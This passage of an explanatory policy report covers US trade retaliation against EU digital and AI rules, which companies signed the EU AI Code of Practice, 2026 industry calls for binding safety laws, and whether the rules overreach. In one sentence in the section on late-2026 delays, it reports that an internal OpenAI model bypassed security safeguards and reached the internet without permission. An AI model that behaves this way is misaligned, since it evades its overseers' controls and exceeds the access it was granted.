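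USTR next decides whether the practice is "actionable". In a case of this kind, it must find that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts US commerce. USTR has broad discretion here because a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement. In the overcapacity case, it found a burden because foreign markets, above all the American one, had to absorb the surplus production, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026). If the EU fined an American AI developer, USTR could cite the fine itself as the burden, without having to trace effects through factories, exports and prices.

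USTR took about eight and a half of the 12 months the law allows for this decision. On 25 November it ruled against 14 of the 16 economies but did not decide on Mexico or Norway. Its finding on the EU was based on cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

The last step is the response, which USTR has so far only proposed. It would impose a 15% tariff on EU goods, minus the ordinary customs duty and any tariff from the forced-labour case, which ended in July. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives the example of a European product that already carries a 5% ordinary duty and a 5% forced-labour tariff. The new tariff would add 5%, for a total of 15%. Written comments are due by 5 January 2027 and a hearing begins on 25 January, so the tariff cannot take effect before 2027.

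The proposed tariff would apply to many products that played no part in the finding. It covers all EU goods except those on a list of exemptions, which includes goods that already face separate national-security tariffs, such as cars and patented medicines. German cars could therefore be exempt from the new tariff even though the car industry was part of the case against the EU, while handbags might be subject to it. A case about AI rules could likewise lead to tariffs on goods from manufacturers all over Europe, although the dispute would be about the Commission's supervision of a few software developers.

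USTR has also proposed an alternative rate of 20% for the EU, which it could apply if it found consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. In principle, an administration could argue that the EU had broken its commitment on "unjustified digital trade barriers". That argument would stretch a case about factories, and there is no sign that USTR plans to make it. But the higher rate gives Washington another threat to use in any dispute over what the EU promised.

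The Commission's reply focused on the 15% limit. Its trade spokesman, Olof Gill, said he expected any measure to respect the limit in full, even when combined with existing duties, and rejected the premise that Europe was a source of structural overcapacity. He also said the EU would keep working with Washington to carry out the Joint Statement, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas "toma nota" de nuevos aranceles de EE.UU* (2026). The main US proposal is within the limit, but the 20% alternative would exceed it.

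### The investigation Trump announced in July 2026

The push for a Section 301 case about digital rules peaked during one week in July. On July 21, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a letter asking Trump to investigate the DMA and DSA. The signatories said the two laws disproportionately affected American companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon. According to ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), 25 members of the House of Representatives signed the letter.

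Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million, or about $1 billion, under the DMA. According to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*, the Commission found that Google had favoured its own search services and had stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store. On 24 July Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported. He said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment". Section 301 does not let him reverse an EU fine, only use trade penalties to press the EU to drop it.

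ANI's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe, tariffs over fines* reproduces the penalties Trump listed: $15 billion for Apple, $3 billion for Meta, $2.5 billion for Amazon and more than $18 billion in total for Google. The Apple figure probably refers to back taxes that the Commission ordered Ireland to collect, which were not a fine. He evidently counted any large sum he believed the EU had made an American technology company pay. He could not have included an AI Act fine on a frontier developer, because the Commission could not yet impose one.

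Greer complained in more detail that recent DMA measures threatened users' privacy and security and amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. He still wanted talks, but said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". In April he had told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to The Korea Times (2026). ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes him that same month describing the American discussions with the Commission about the DMA as the first ever.

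Trump promised to open the investigation "immediately", but indirect evidence suggests that USTR had not done so by late November. In May, before Trump's announcement, USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed the old digital-tax investigations but none into the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. According to SBS, Politico reported on 22 November, citing three people familiar with the matter, that USTR was still preparing to investigate digital rules, including the DMA. Six days later, in a column for Townhall, a conservative American outlet, John Czwartacki was still urging the administration to open "President Trump's investigation". Czwartacki worked in the first Trump administration and wants the case to go ahead, so he would have had no reason to overlook it if it had begun.

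Greer may be delaying the case to keep it as leverage in his talks with the Commission, or USTR may have been busy with the overcapacity case. The threat would be real either way. Czwartacki points out that Trump can act under Section 301 without Congress, where his party has just lost its majority, and this could make trade cases more attractive to him.

### How an AI Act fine could lead to tariffs

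In its public trade threats, Washington has not demanded changes to the systemic-risk rules. Its clearest request about those rules, the letter of April 2025, came through diplomatic channels, and reports of it mention no tariff. The EU therefore faces no particular tariff for keeping Article 55, but enforcing the article against an American company could provoke the same reaction as the Google fines.

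A fine is the most likely trigger for a trade threat. Trump's threats of September 2025 and July 2026 both came within a day or so of a fine on Google, though the fines came under different laws. He would probably object to a similar fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it concerned safety. The fine could easily be large enough to attract his attention, since a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined slightly more than Google was in July.

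His relations with Anthropic might matter too. In September 2026 he boasted of stopping the company from doing bad things, and he might be slower to defend a company he dislikes. But he has argued that the fines take money from America, and that argument would apply to Anthropic as much as to Google.

An AI Act case could also provoke Washington before the Commission imposed a fine, for example if the Commission demanded a model's source code to evaluate it. Greer has already called DMA measures a form of forced technology transfer, and USTR opened a Section 301 case over China's technology-transfer policies in 2017. The comparison would be weak, since the AI Act protects trade secrets and the Commission would examine the model, not hand it to a European competitor. Greer could still make it in a Section 301 notice, and USTR itself would decide whether the practice was unreasonable.

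To retaliate against an AI safety fine, the US would probably need a new investigation or a broad one already under way. Mason notes that Trump could revive a dormant investigation into digital services taxes instead of waiting months for a new one, but a case about taxes would be a poor legal basis for this. An investigation into "discrimination against American technology firms", the category on Greer's list in February, would fit much better. If USTR opened a case that broad because of the DMA, it could add a later AI Act fine to the complaint without opening a new case.

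Brazil is a partial precedent for such a broad case. USTR opened an investigation into Brazil in July 2025 that covered digital trade and electronic payments alongside ethanol, corruption and deforestation, and has since taken action. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* reports that Brazil nevertheless kept its proposal for a digital competition law modelled partly on the DMA. The mixture of complaints makes it hard to tell how much digital trade contributed to the US action.

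A new case could move quickly. The forced-labour investigation opened on 12 March 2026 and led to tariffs in late July, little more than four months later. A developer's appeal against an AI Act fine could take much longer in the EU courts, so European exporters might be paying a tariff before any judge had decided whether the fine was lawful. American courts could also intervene. Two small businesses have already sued over the forced-labour tariffs, arguing that the administration unlawfully used Section 301 to replace earlier tariffs it had lost.

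The Joint Statement gives Washington a reason not to retaliate with tariffs. If USTR adopts its overcapacity proposal, most EU goods that are not exempt will already be at the 15% ceiling, and a further tariff on them over AI rules would exceed it. That would break the central US promise in the deal and give the EU less reason to keep its side. Trump's promise of a "substantial" tariff in July suggests he might accept those consequences. Fees on European services would avoid the problem, and USTR has already named Mistral as a possible target.

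## Which companies signed the Code of Practice, and which refused?

Most of the leading American developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, although their government had objected to it that spring. Meta refused to sign any of it. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic pressed harder for binding safety laws, but they mostly addressed American lawmakers, so their calls are weak evidence that they support the EU's rules.

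### Who is on the list

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters and included a separate note on xAI. The table covers the developers most relevant to the systemic-risk rules.

| Developer | Chapters signed | Stated reason, reservation or public position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | A workable way to meet the EU's rules and grow in Europe |
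| Anthropic | All three | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | All three | Concerned about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets |
| Microsoft | All three | Its president called signing likely on the day Meta refused |
| Amazon | All three | Among the first signatories on 1 August 2025 |
| Mistral | All three | Also asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act |
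| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Safety and Security only | Objected to the other parts, above all on copyright |
| Meta | None | "Legal uncertainties" and measures beyond the AI Act |

The total of 21 signatories overstates support for the safety chapter, which applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. A software firm such as ServiceNow can sign all three chapters and take on none of the safety commitments in practice, unless it builds such a model.

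The list has also become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported some 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The largest American signatories, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were on the list then and remain on it. Like Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

Some signatories were more enthusiastic than others. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to comply and to expand its presence in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A few days after Meta refused, Anthropic said it would sign and praised the Code's principles. Microsoft's president was more cautious, telling Reuters (2025) only that the company would likely sign.

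Google signed with explicit reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on the company's blog at the end of July 2025 that the final Code was better than the early drafts, but that the Code and the Act could still slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that would expose trade secrets. The US Mission had raised copyright and trade secrets in its April commentary on the draft, and Google evidently thought the final text had not fully dealt with either.

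A company could sign the Code and still object to the AI Act, as Mistral did. In early July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was one of 44 business leaders who asked the Commission to delay the Act for two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). Within about two weeks, Mistral said it would sign the Code. In 2026 Mensch and six others complained in an op-ed that Europe "is still debating regulation", as The Stack reported. Signing was consistent with these objections because the duties were about to apply whether Mistral liked them or not, and the Code offered a relatively predictable way to meet them.

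### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn that the company had reviewed it carefully and would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

Kaplan objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*. He also argued that this overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build products on the models. He said Meta shared the concerns of the European businesses that had asked for a delay.

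He did not say which measures he meant, so it is unclear whether Meta objected mainly to the safety chapter, copyright or the documentation rules. In February, he had called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible", and the revisions made over the next five months did not satisfy Meta.

Refusing to sign could help more with one of the two legal complaints than with the other. If the Code goes beyond the Act, a company can avoid the extra requirements by not signing, because the Code is voluntary. Legal uncertainty is harder to escape. Meta still has to work out what Article 55 means by adequate cybersecurity or a state-of-the-art evaluation, without the Code's detailed commitments to rely on. The Commission presents the Code as a source of more legal certainty. Kaplan could still be right that it creates uncertainty, because a broadly worded commitment can leave a signatory unsure what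 it has promised. In that case, Meta has avoided this uncertainty by not signing but taken on uncertainty about what the Act requires.

Meta refused to sign even after the Commission had made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out. If Meta had objected only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Either it objected to something in every chapter, or it thought a partial signature was not worth having.

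Meta may have refused because it had built its AI strategy around releasing model weights for anyone to download, which makes it difficult to monitor a model or keep its safeguards in place after release. Kaplan did not make this argument, though, and Mistral signed even though it also publishes weights.

### Why xAI signed only one chapter

xAI chose the chapter with the heaviest duties and left out the two that apply to every provider. In a post on X in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety and would therefore sign the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it singled out the copyright provisions as overreach.

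The choice of chapters fits that explanation, since a company that opposed systemic-risk rules as such would be unlikely to volunteer for the safety chapter. Musk's later behaviour is also consistent with it. In September 2026 he quickly embraced an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

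xAI's signature is also awkward for anyone who treats American companies' complaints about the Code as a single objection. Several of the complaints were about copyright, which has nothing to do with whether a model might help someone build a weapon. The EU could in principle settle the copyright dispute without touching the safety rules.

xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, but it must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, which the other two cover. The Commission notes on its signatory page that xAI must show compliance with those duties by "alternative adequate means". Meta must do the same.

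### What refusal changes in practice

Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it must do more to show that it meets them. Suppose each company has to test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. OpenAI can point to the relevant commitments in the Code, and the AI Office can check whether OpenAI has kept them. Meta first has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate, and then show that it followed the method.

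EU officials also indicated in July 2025 that Meta can expect closer scrutiny than the signatories, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. This need not be a punishment, because the AI Office would start with less information about what Meta has promised to do and so would have to ask it more questions.

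Refusing to sign probably also reduces Meta's influence somewhat. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently. Its discussions could shape what the AI Office comes to regard as normal practice, and the AI Office may well judge Meta's alternative methods against that practice.

Meta's refusal to sign doesn't show whether it complies with the law. Any new Meta model above the compute threshold, including one in its Muse series, has to meet the systemic-risk duties from the day Meta offers it in the EU. Meta could meet them using only its own methods. The AI Office might have asked Meta many questions without the public knowing, because Article 55 makes the information authorities obtain confidential.

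A developer can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the EU. Meta has withheld models from Europe before. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But the systemic-risk duties were still a year away, and the decision stemmed from a dispute over data protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training.

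The delays of late 2026 also don't show that EU rules keep models out of Europe. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic has postponed the first main stage of training for its next model until at least January because, Amodei says, he wants better safety and security first. Both decisions affect customers everywhere, whereas a company trying to avoid the AI Act would release its model in America and hold it back in Europe.

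### The calls for binding rules in 2026

Anthropic had supported some regulation for years, but in June 2026 Amodei asked for considerably more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI and require testing for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The first three overlap with risks that the EU's safety chapter already requires signatories to consider.

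OpenAI took a similar position that month, when chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder found this somewhat awkward given the company's own very ambitious goals. The proposal also conflicted with the Trump administration's position, since Michael Kratsios had told the Delhi summit in February that the US totally rejected global governance of AI.

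On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Six days later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, was in Washington to meet members of Congress. He told reporters that OpenAI favoured a federal framework from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. OpenAI also backed a bipartisan Senate proposal on catastrophic risks that was still being developed. "Whatever we can get through," he said, according to NDTV Profit. His remark suggests that OpenAI wanted a federal law fairly soon and was flexible about its contents.

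Amodei published two essays that autumn. In one, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed first giving outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

The second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

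- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have supervisors working on site.
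- A much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial period of 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei did not propose values for those thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He has begun to apply parts of the plan to Anthropic. According to Lotz, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose. A long wait would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage if its competitors did not have to wait too, and Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough for the whole industry.

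Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for shared safety standards. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, a passage quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. AIAIAI.FYI, a news aggregator relaying Axios, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) that the leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for limits as well.

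### Do these calls extend to the EU's rules?

The companies' requests of September and November mainly concern American law. Lehane named bills in Congress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei presented his five principles as the basis for US federal legislation. OpenAI's June proposal was international, but it was for a new body to coordinate AI projects, which would be quite different from the AI Act.

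Amodei's plan overlaps considerably with the EU's rules and goes further in places. Article 55 already requires risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reports. The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but Amodei would let a regulator stop a company from training one. He would also have an agency set the capability thresholds, whereas the EU leaves each developer to define the level of risk it accepts. Anyone who wants these rules in the US would find it hard to argue that the EU's duties are too strict in principle.

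He could argue without contradicting himself that a second regulator is a bad idea. A company might accept demanding tests from an American agency but resent repeating them for Brussels in a different format, on a different deadline, and with more officials seeing its trade secrets. It might also trust its own government more with a model that has military uses. Kratsios has encouraged countries to govern AI within their own borders, and a strong federal law would help Washington argue that the EU should defer to American supervision of American developers.

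Amodei's views on US state laws suggest he might tolerate more than one regulator. He wants any federal bill to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, which would leave companies with several sets of rules inside the US. The same reasoning could apply to Europe, but he made the point about state laws like California's and New York's. His September proposal for common standards among companies in democratic countries is also compatible with a European role, though it wouldn't require anyone to adopt the AI Act.

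The better evidence of the two companies' position on the EU's rules is that both signed the full Code in 2025 and gave favourable reasons for doing so. They were therefore willing to work within the EU's system, at least before the Commission could fine anyone. Either company would show much stronger support by defending the rules in Washington, or by accepting a burdensome demand from the AI Office without asking the US government for help.

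### Who gains from regulation?

The companies that want binding rules have commercial reasons to want them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that AI companies seemed to be asking for barriers to entry, adding, "That sure sounds like moat digging," according to NDTV Profit. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

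Ferguson was talking about exemptions from antitrust law that would let the companies coordinate on safety. Lehane said the same day that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption. Sacks's charge applies more directly to Amodei's legislation, but that plan would exempt smaller, non-frontier companies, so a new company could grow for some time before it had to pay for embedded evaluators and mandatory audits. The rules could still protect the leaders from a rival that was about to catch up, particularly if the waiting period applied to both and the leaders already had better models to sell.

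Investors are another possible audience. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites experts who told the Associated Press that warnings about AI could help the companies politically before the midterm elections and make them look like careful market leaders before they sold shares. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of existential risk also distracted from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, UA.News reports, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later.

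Anthropic was asking for regulation long before it had shares to sell, although the timing is suggestive. Its caution also puts it at a competitive disadvantage now. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set Anthropic back less than it sounds, because the company is continuing some smaller-scale research in the meantime. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

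Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced technology such as Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Business Times. The bills could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they would also disadvantage Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Opponents of the EU's rules have just as much at stake. Meta avoids the Code's disclosure commitments and keeps more freedom to choose its own safety methods, and it presumably thought this was worth the extra scrutiny. xAI avoids copyright commitments that might limit its training data. Mistral would gain from a delay to the law if it is behind the American leaders and wants to spend its money on catching up. Signing could also serve a company's interests. OpenAI wanted to grow in Europe, and a company that expects to sell there for years has good reason to stay on workable terms with the regulator.

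## Do the rules overreach?

Critics accuse the EU of overreach on four grounds: that the Code of Practice demands more than the AI Act, that the EU is governing conduct in America, that the rules discriminate against American firms, and that the burden is excessive. The Code does demand more than the Act in several places, although a company can avoid the extra demands by not signing. The EU does affect how American developers train their models, but only the models they want to sell in Europe. Little in the text of the rules supports the charge of discrimination. The burden looks modest for the largest developers but could be heavy for a small one, and most of the cost figures that critics quote are for other rules.

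### Does the Code demand more than the Act?

A measure in the Code's safety chapter overreaches if it creates a new duty rather than explaining one already in the Act. The chapter's length is weak evidence of overreach. Article 55 sets out its four duties in a few sentences and the chapter runs to 40 pages, but a code has to spell out terms such as "adequate" to be useful.

Critics have objected most to external evaluation. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model and conduct adversarial testing, but does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114, which explains the requirement, mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" suggests a developer's own tests can be enough.

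The Code (Samwald et al.) makes outside testing the default. A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own team. It can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

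There is a good case for requiring external testing, since a developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find it safe. But that does not show that legislators enacted such a requirement. They considered external testing and mentioned it only in a recital, as one of two options.

The Code has included outside tests since its first draft, and The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* described them as a new feature of that draft. An industry paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that "non-restrictive" access for outsiders went far beyond industry norms. It also objected to requiring companies to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment and to report every six months on whether they were following their own frameworks.

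The drafters made concessions on all three points. The final chapter refers to "adequate" access and "adequate" staffing, and the framework assessment is normally annual. Outside evaluators must have security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. A developer must still update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The clearest addition to the Act is a requirement to give outside evaluators access to models after release, which Article 55 does not contain. Signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

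The deadlines for reporting incidents are easier to defend, because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and does not say how long that is. Under the Code, a signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Most of these rules only interpret the Act, but the cybersecurity category goes a little further. It includes the theft of model weights, which is not on the Act's list of serious incidents and might not have hurt anyone yet.

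Article 55 of the Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks from a model's development, release or use. The Code also commits signatories to proceed with any of these only if they have found the risks acceptable. A developer that had done everything it could to make a model safer might argue that it had met the Act's duty, but as a signatory it would still have to stop if the remaining risk was too high. This difference is smaller in practice because each developer defines "acceptable" for itself.

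The Code goes beyond the Act in places, as the US Mission suggested in April 2025 and Meta complained that July. But a voluntary code cannot create legal duties, so the Commission could not lawfully fine Meta just for failing to hire outside evaluators. It would have to show that Meta's own testing did not meet the requirements of Article 55.

The EU has endorsed the Code as adequate, which means that following it is enough to comply with the Act. Some of the Code's measures may still go beyond what the Act requires, because a code that required twice as much would also be adequate.

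The charge would become much more serious if the AI Office used the Code as a minimum for everyone. CSET already describes the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice", and an official judging an unfamiliar method will be tempted to compare it with the Code line by line. If the AI Office rejected a method only because it differed from the Code, the Code would no longer be voluntary in practice, and the developer would have a strong argument in court.

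### Does the EU govern conduct in America?

The AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. The EU cannot give orders to a company merely because it trains a model in Texas, but it can set conditions for selling that model in Europe. Governments routinely set such conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients, and a factory that refuses inspection may lose access to the American market.

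Inside Sources' *Europe's Rules Could Cost America the AI Race* rejects this kind of reasoning. It treats the Act and an EU law on corporate sustainability as part of an attempt to impose "sweeping, extraterritorial regulations" on American companies. A complaint this broad would apply to almost any product standard exporters must meet, including many American ones.

The charge of overreach is harder to answer when it is limited to what the EU requires during training, because those requirements will usually affect the model that Americans use as well. Developers can vary some safeguards by region, such as filters on what users may ask, but they can hardly train a second frontier model for Europeans. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the compute threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and today's leading models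 are far above that threshold.

Some of the requirements do apply during training. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, because companies allocate computing power well in advance. Suppose a Californian company reserves enough chips in March for a run ending in August. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it may have to notify the AI Office in March, months before any European can use the model.

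A signatory to the Code also agrees to test the model at chosen points during training. It must check the backgrounds of staff who could access the unreleased weights, or achieve the same protection another way. It gives the AI Office a high-level description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and may also have to report discoveries that materially change the risks, such as a new way to make models more capable. All of this concerns work done in American offices, and some of the information is highly commercially sensitive.

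Supporters of the rules reply that harm crosses borders too. If thieves steal a model's weights from a data centre in Oregon and use them to attack a hospital in Lyon, the EU has an interest in how well that data centre was guarded. Supporters would find it strange if the EU could regulate a chatbot that Europeans use but not the security of the model behind it.

This reply is persuasive about cybersecurity and weapons, but it would justify more authority than the EU claims. The same thieves could steal a model never offered in Europe, and the Act would generally not apply to that model, though the treatment of models still in testing is disputed. The argument from harm would also entitle the US to supervise Mistral and China to supervise every developer. If several large markets made conflicting demands about training, a developer could not satisfy them all with one model.

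The Code reduces this danger a little. Signatories can redact their reports to the AI Office where their own country's national-security laws require it, so an American developer can report without breaking those laws. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects as the Code.

The EU does influence conduct in America, but that doesn't mean it has no right to, since the US attaches similar conditions to access to its own market. A developer can stay out of Europe, though it would lose some 450 million potential customers, and the Commission can restrict a model only in the EU market. The critics' best remaining objection is to particular demands, such as the disclosure of future plans, which the EU could narrow without giving up its right to regulate what companies sell in its market.

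### Do the rules discriminate against American firms?

The fullest recent version of this charge is the September 2026 analysis that Nagrath wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF takes money from technology companies, and its listed supporters have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The AI Act affects all four, which is a good reason to check the figures but not to dismiss them. The main ones, with their sources, are:

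- Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European (Epoch AI).
- One annual count recorded 40 foundation models from the US and three from Europe (Stanford's AI Index for 2025).
- About 70% of all foundation models since 2017 came from the US (Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness).
- American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones 0.03% (StatCounter, which measures web traffic).

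Only the Epoch count directly concerns the systemic-risk duties. In that count, American companies make up 58% of the developers covered, a clear majority but well below their 95% share of chatbot traffic. Nagrath also uses figures about health care and policing to argue that American firms will pay most of the Act's costs. Those figures concern "high-risk AI systems", a separate category of products for sensitive uses such as hiring or law enforcement. Training a large model does not make a frontier developer subject to the duties for that category.

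Article 55 treats American and European companies in the same position equally, although the figures show an unequal effect. Its threshold is measured in computing operations, and a French company that reaches it has the same duties as a Californian one.

A neutral rule can still be discriminatory if legislators chose the criterion because it would hit foreigners. Critics usually make this argument about the DMA. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster 2026), another ITIF piece, notes that the EU designated five American companies under that law and only one Chinese service. It adds that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR while supplying 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. But the more natural comparison would be with the share of Europeans' personal data that American companies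 hold, because personal data is what the GDPR protects.

The EU's earlier rules have fallen mainly on American companies, so Article 55 deserves some suspicion, but its compute threshold holds up fairly well. The threshold is crude, but it does pick out models that are expensive to train and usually capable, and it isn't set just high enough to exempt a leading European company. Mistral, the leading European developer, is probably the one European company in the Epoch count. It has signed the whole Code and has no exemption.

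The political reactions also fit poorly with the idea that the EU designed the rules to protect European firms. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes a general complaint from European industry that the Act and the Code go too far, and Draghi's report named the Act among the "onerous" barriers holding back European technology. During the drafting, some civil society groups complained of almost the opposite, that the AI Office and the Code's drafters had given American technology companies privileged access.

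The Code may favor European developers in practice, a point American critics seldom make. It lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports. An American start-up would qualify too, but European developers are more likely to be small, so they could benefit more often.

Nagrath also argues that fines based on worldwide turnover punish diversified American companies. She compares Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025 with its projected annual AI revenue of about $13 billion. She uses the Act's top rate of 7%, which would allow a fine of $19.7 billion, more than Microsoft's AI revenue. The maximum for breaching the systemic-risk duties is 3%, which could still mean a fine of $8.5 billion, or about 65% of the AI revenue.

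The formula can produce startlingly large fines for diversified companies of any nationality. China's Alibaba earns most of its money from online shopping, and a fine over its AI models could reflect all of those sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are American but sell little except AI, so the formula doesn't particularly disadvantage them. The EU also has a practical reason to count all sales, because a fine based on AI sales alone might be too small to matter to a company like Microsoft.

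Nagrath also argues that Chinese developers face no comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe. It is mostly true that they have less European revenue at stake, but the duties are no lighter for companies that sell less. Four of the 12 developers in the Epoch count are neither American nor European. Any of them that offers an above-threshold model in the EU has to do the same tests as OpenAI and pay for them out of much smaller European sales.

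Chinese developers may also have more work to do than American ones. *Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight developers with the Code. It lists a safety framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The five American companies have therefore already done part of what the EU asks.

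As written, the rules affect American firms more than others but apply the same requirements to all. Enforcement could still be discriminatory if, for example, the Commission pursued OpenAI for something it overlooked at Mistral. Critics would then have the evidence of discrimination they currently lack.

### Is the burden excessive?

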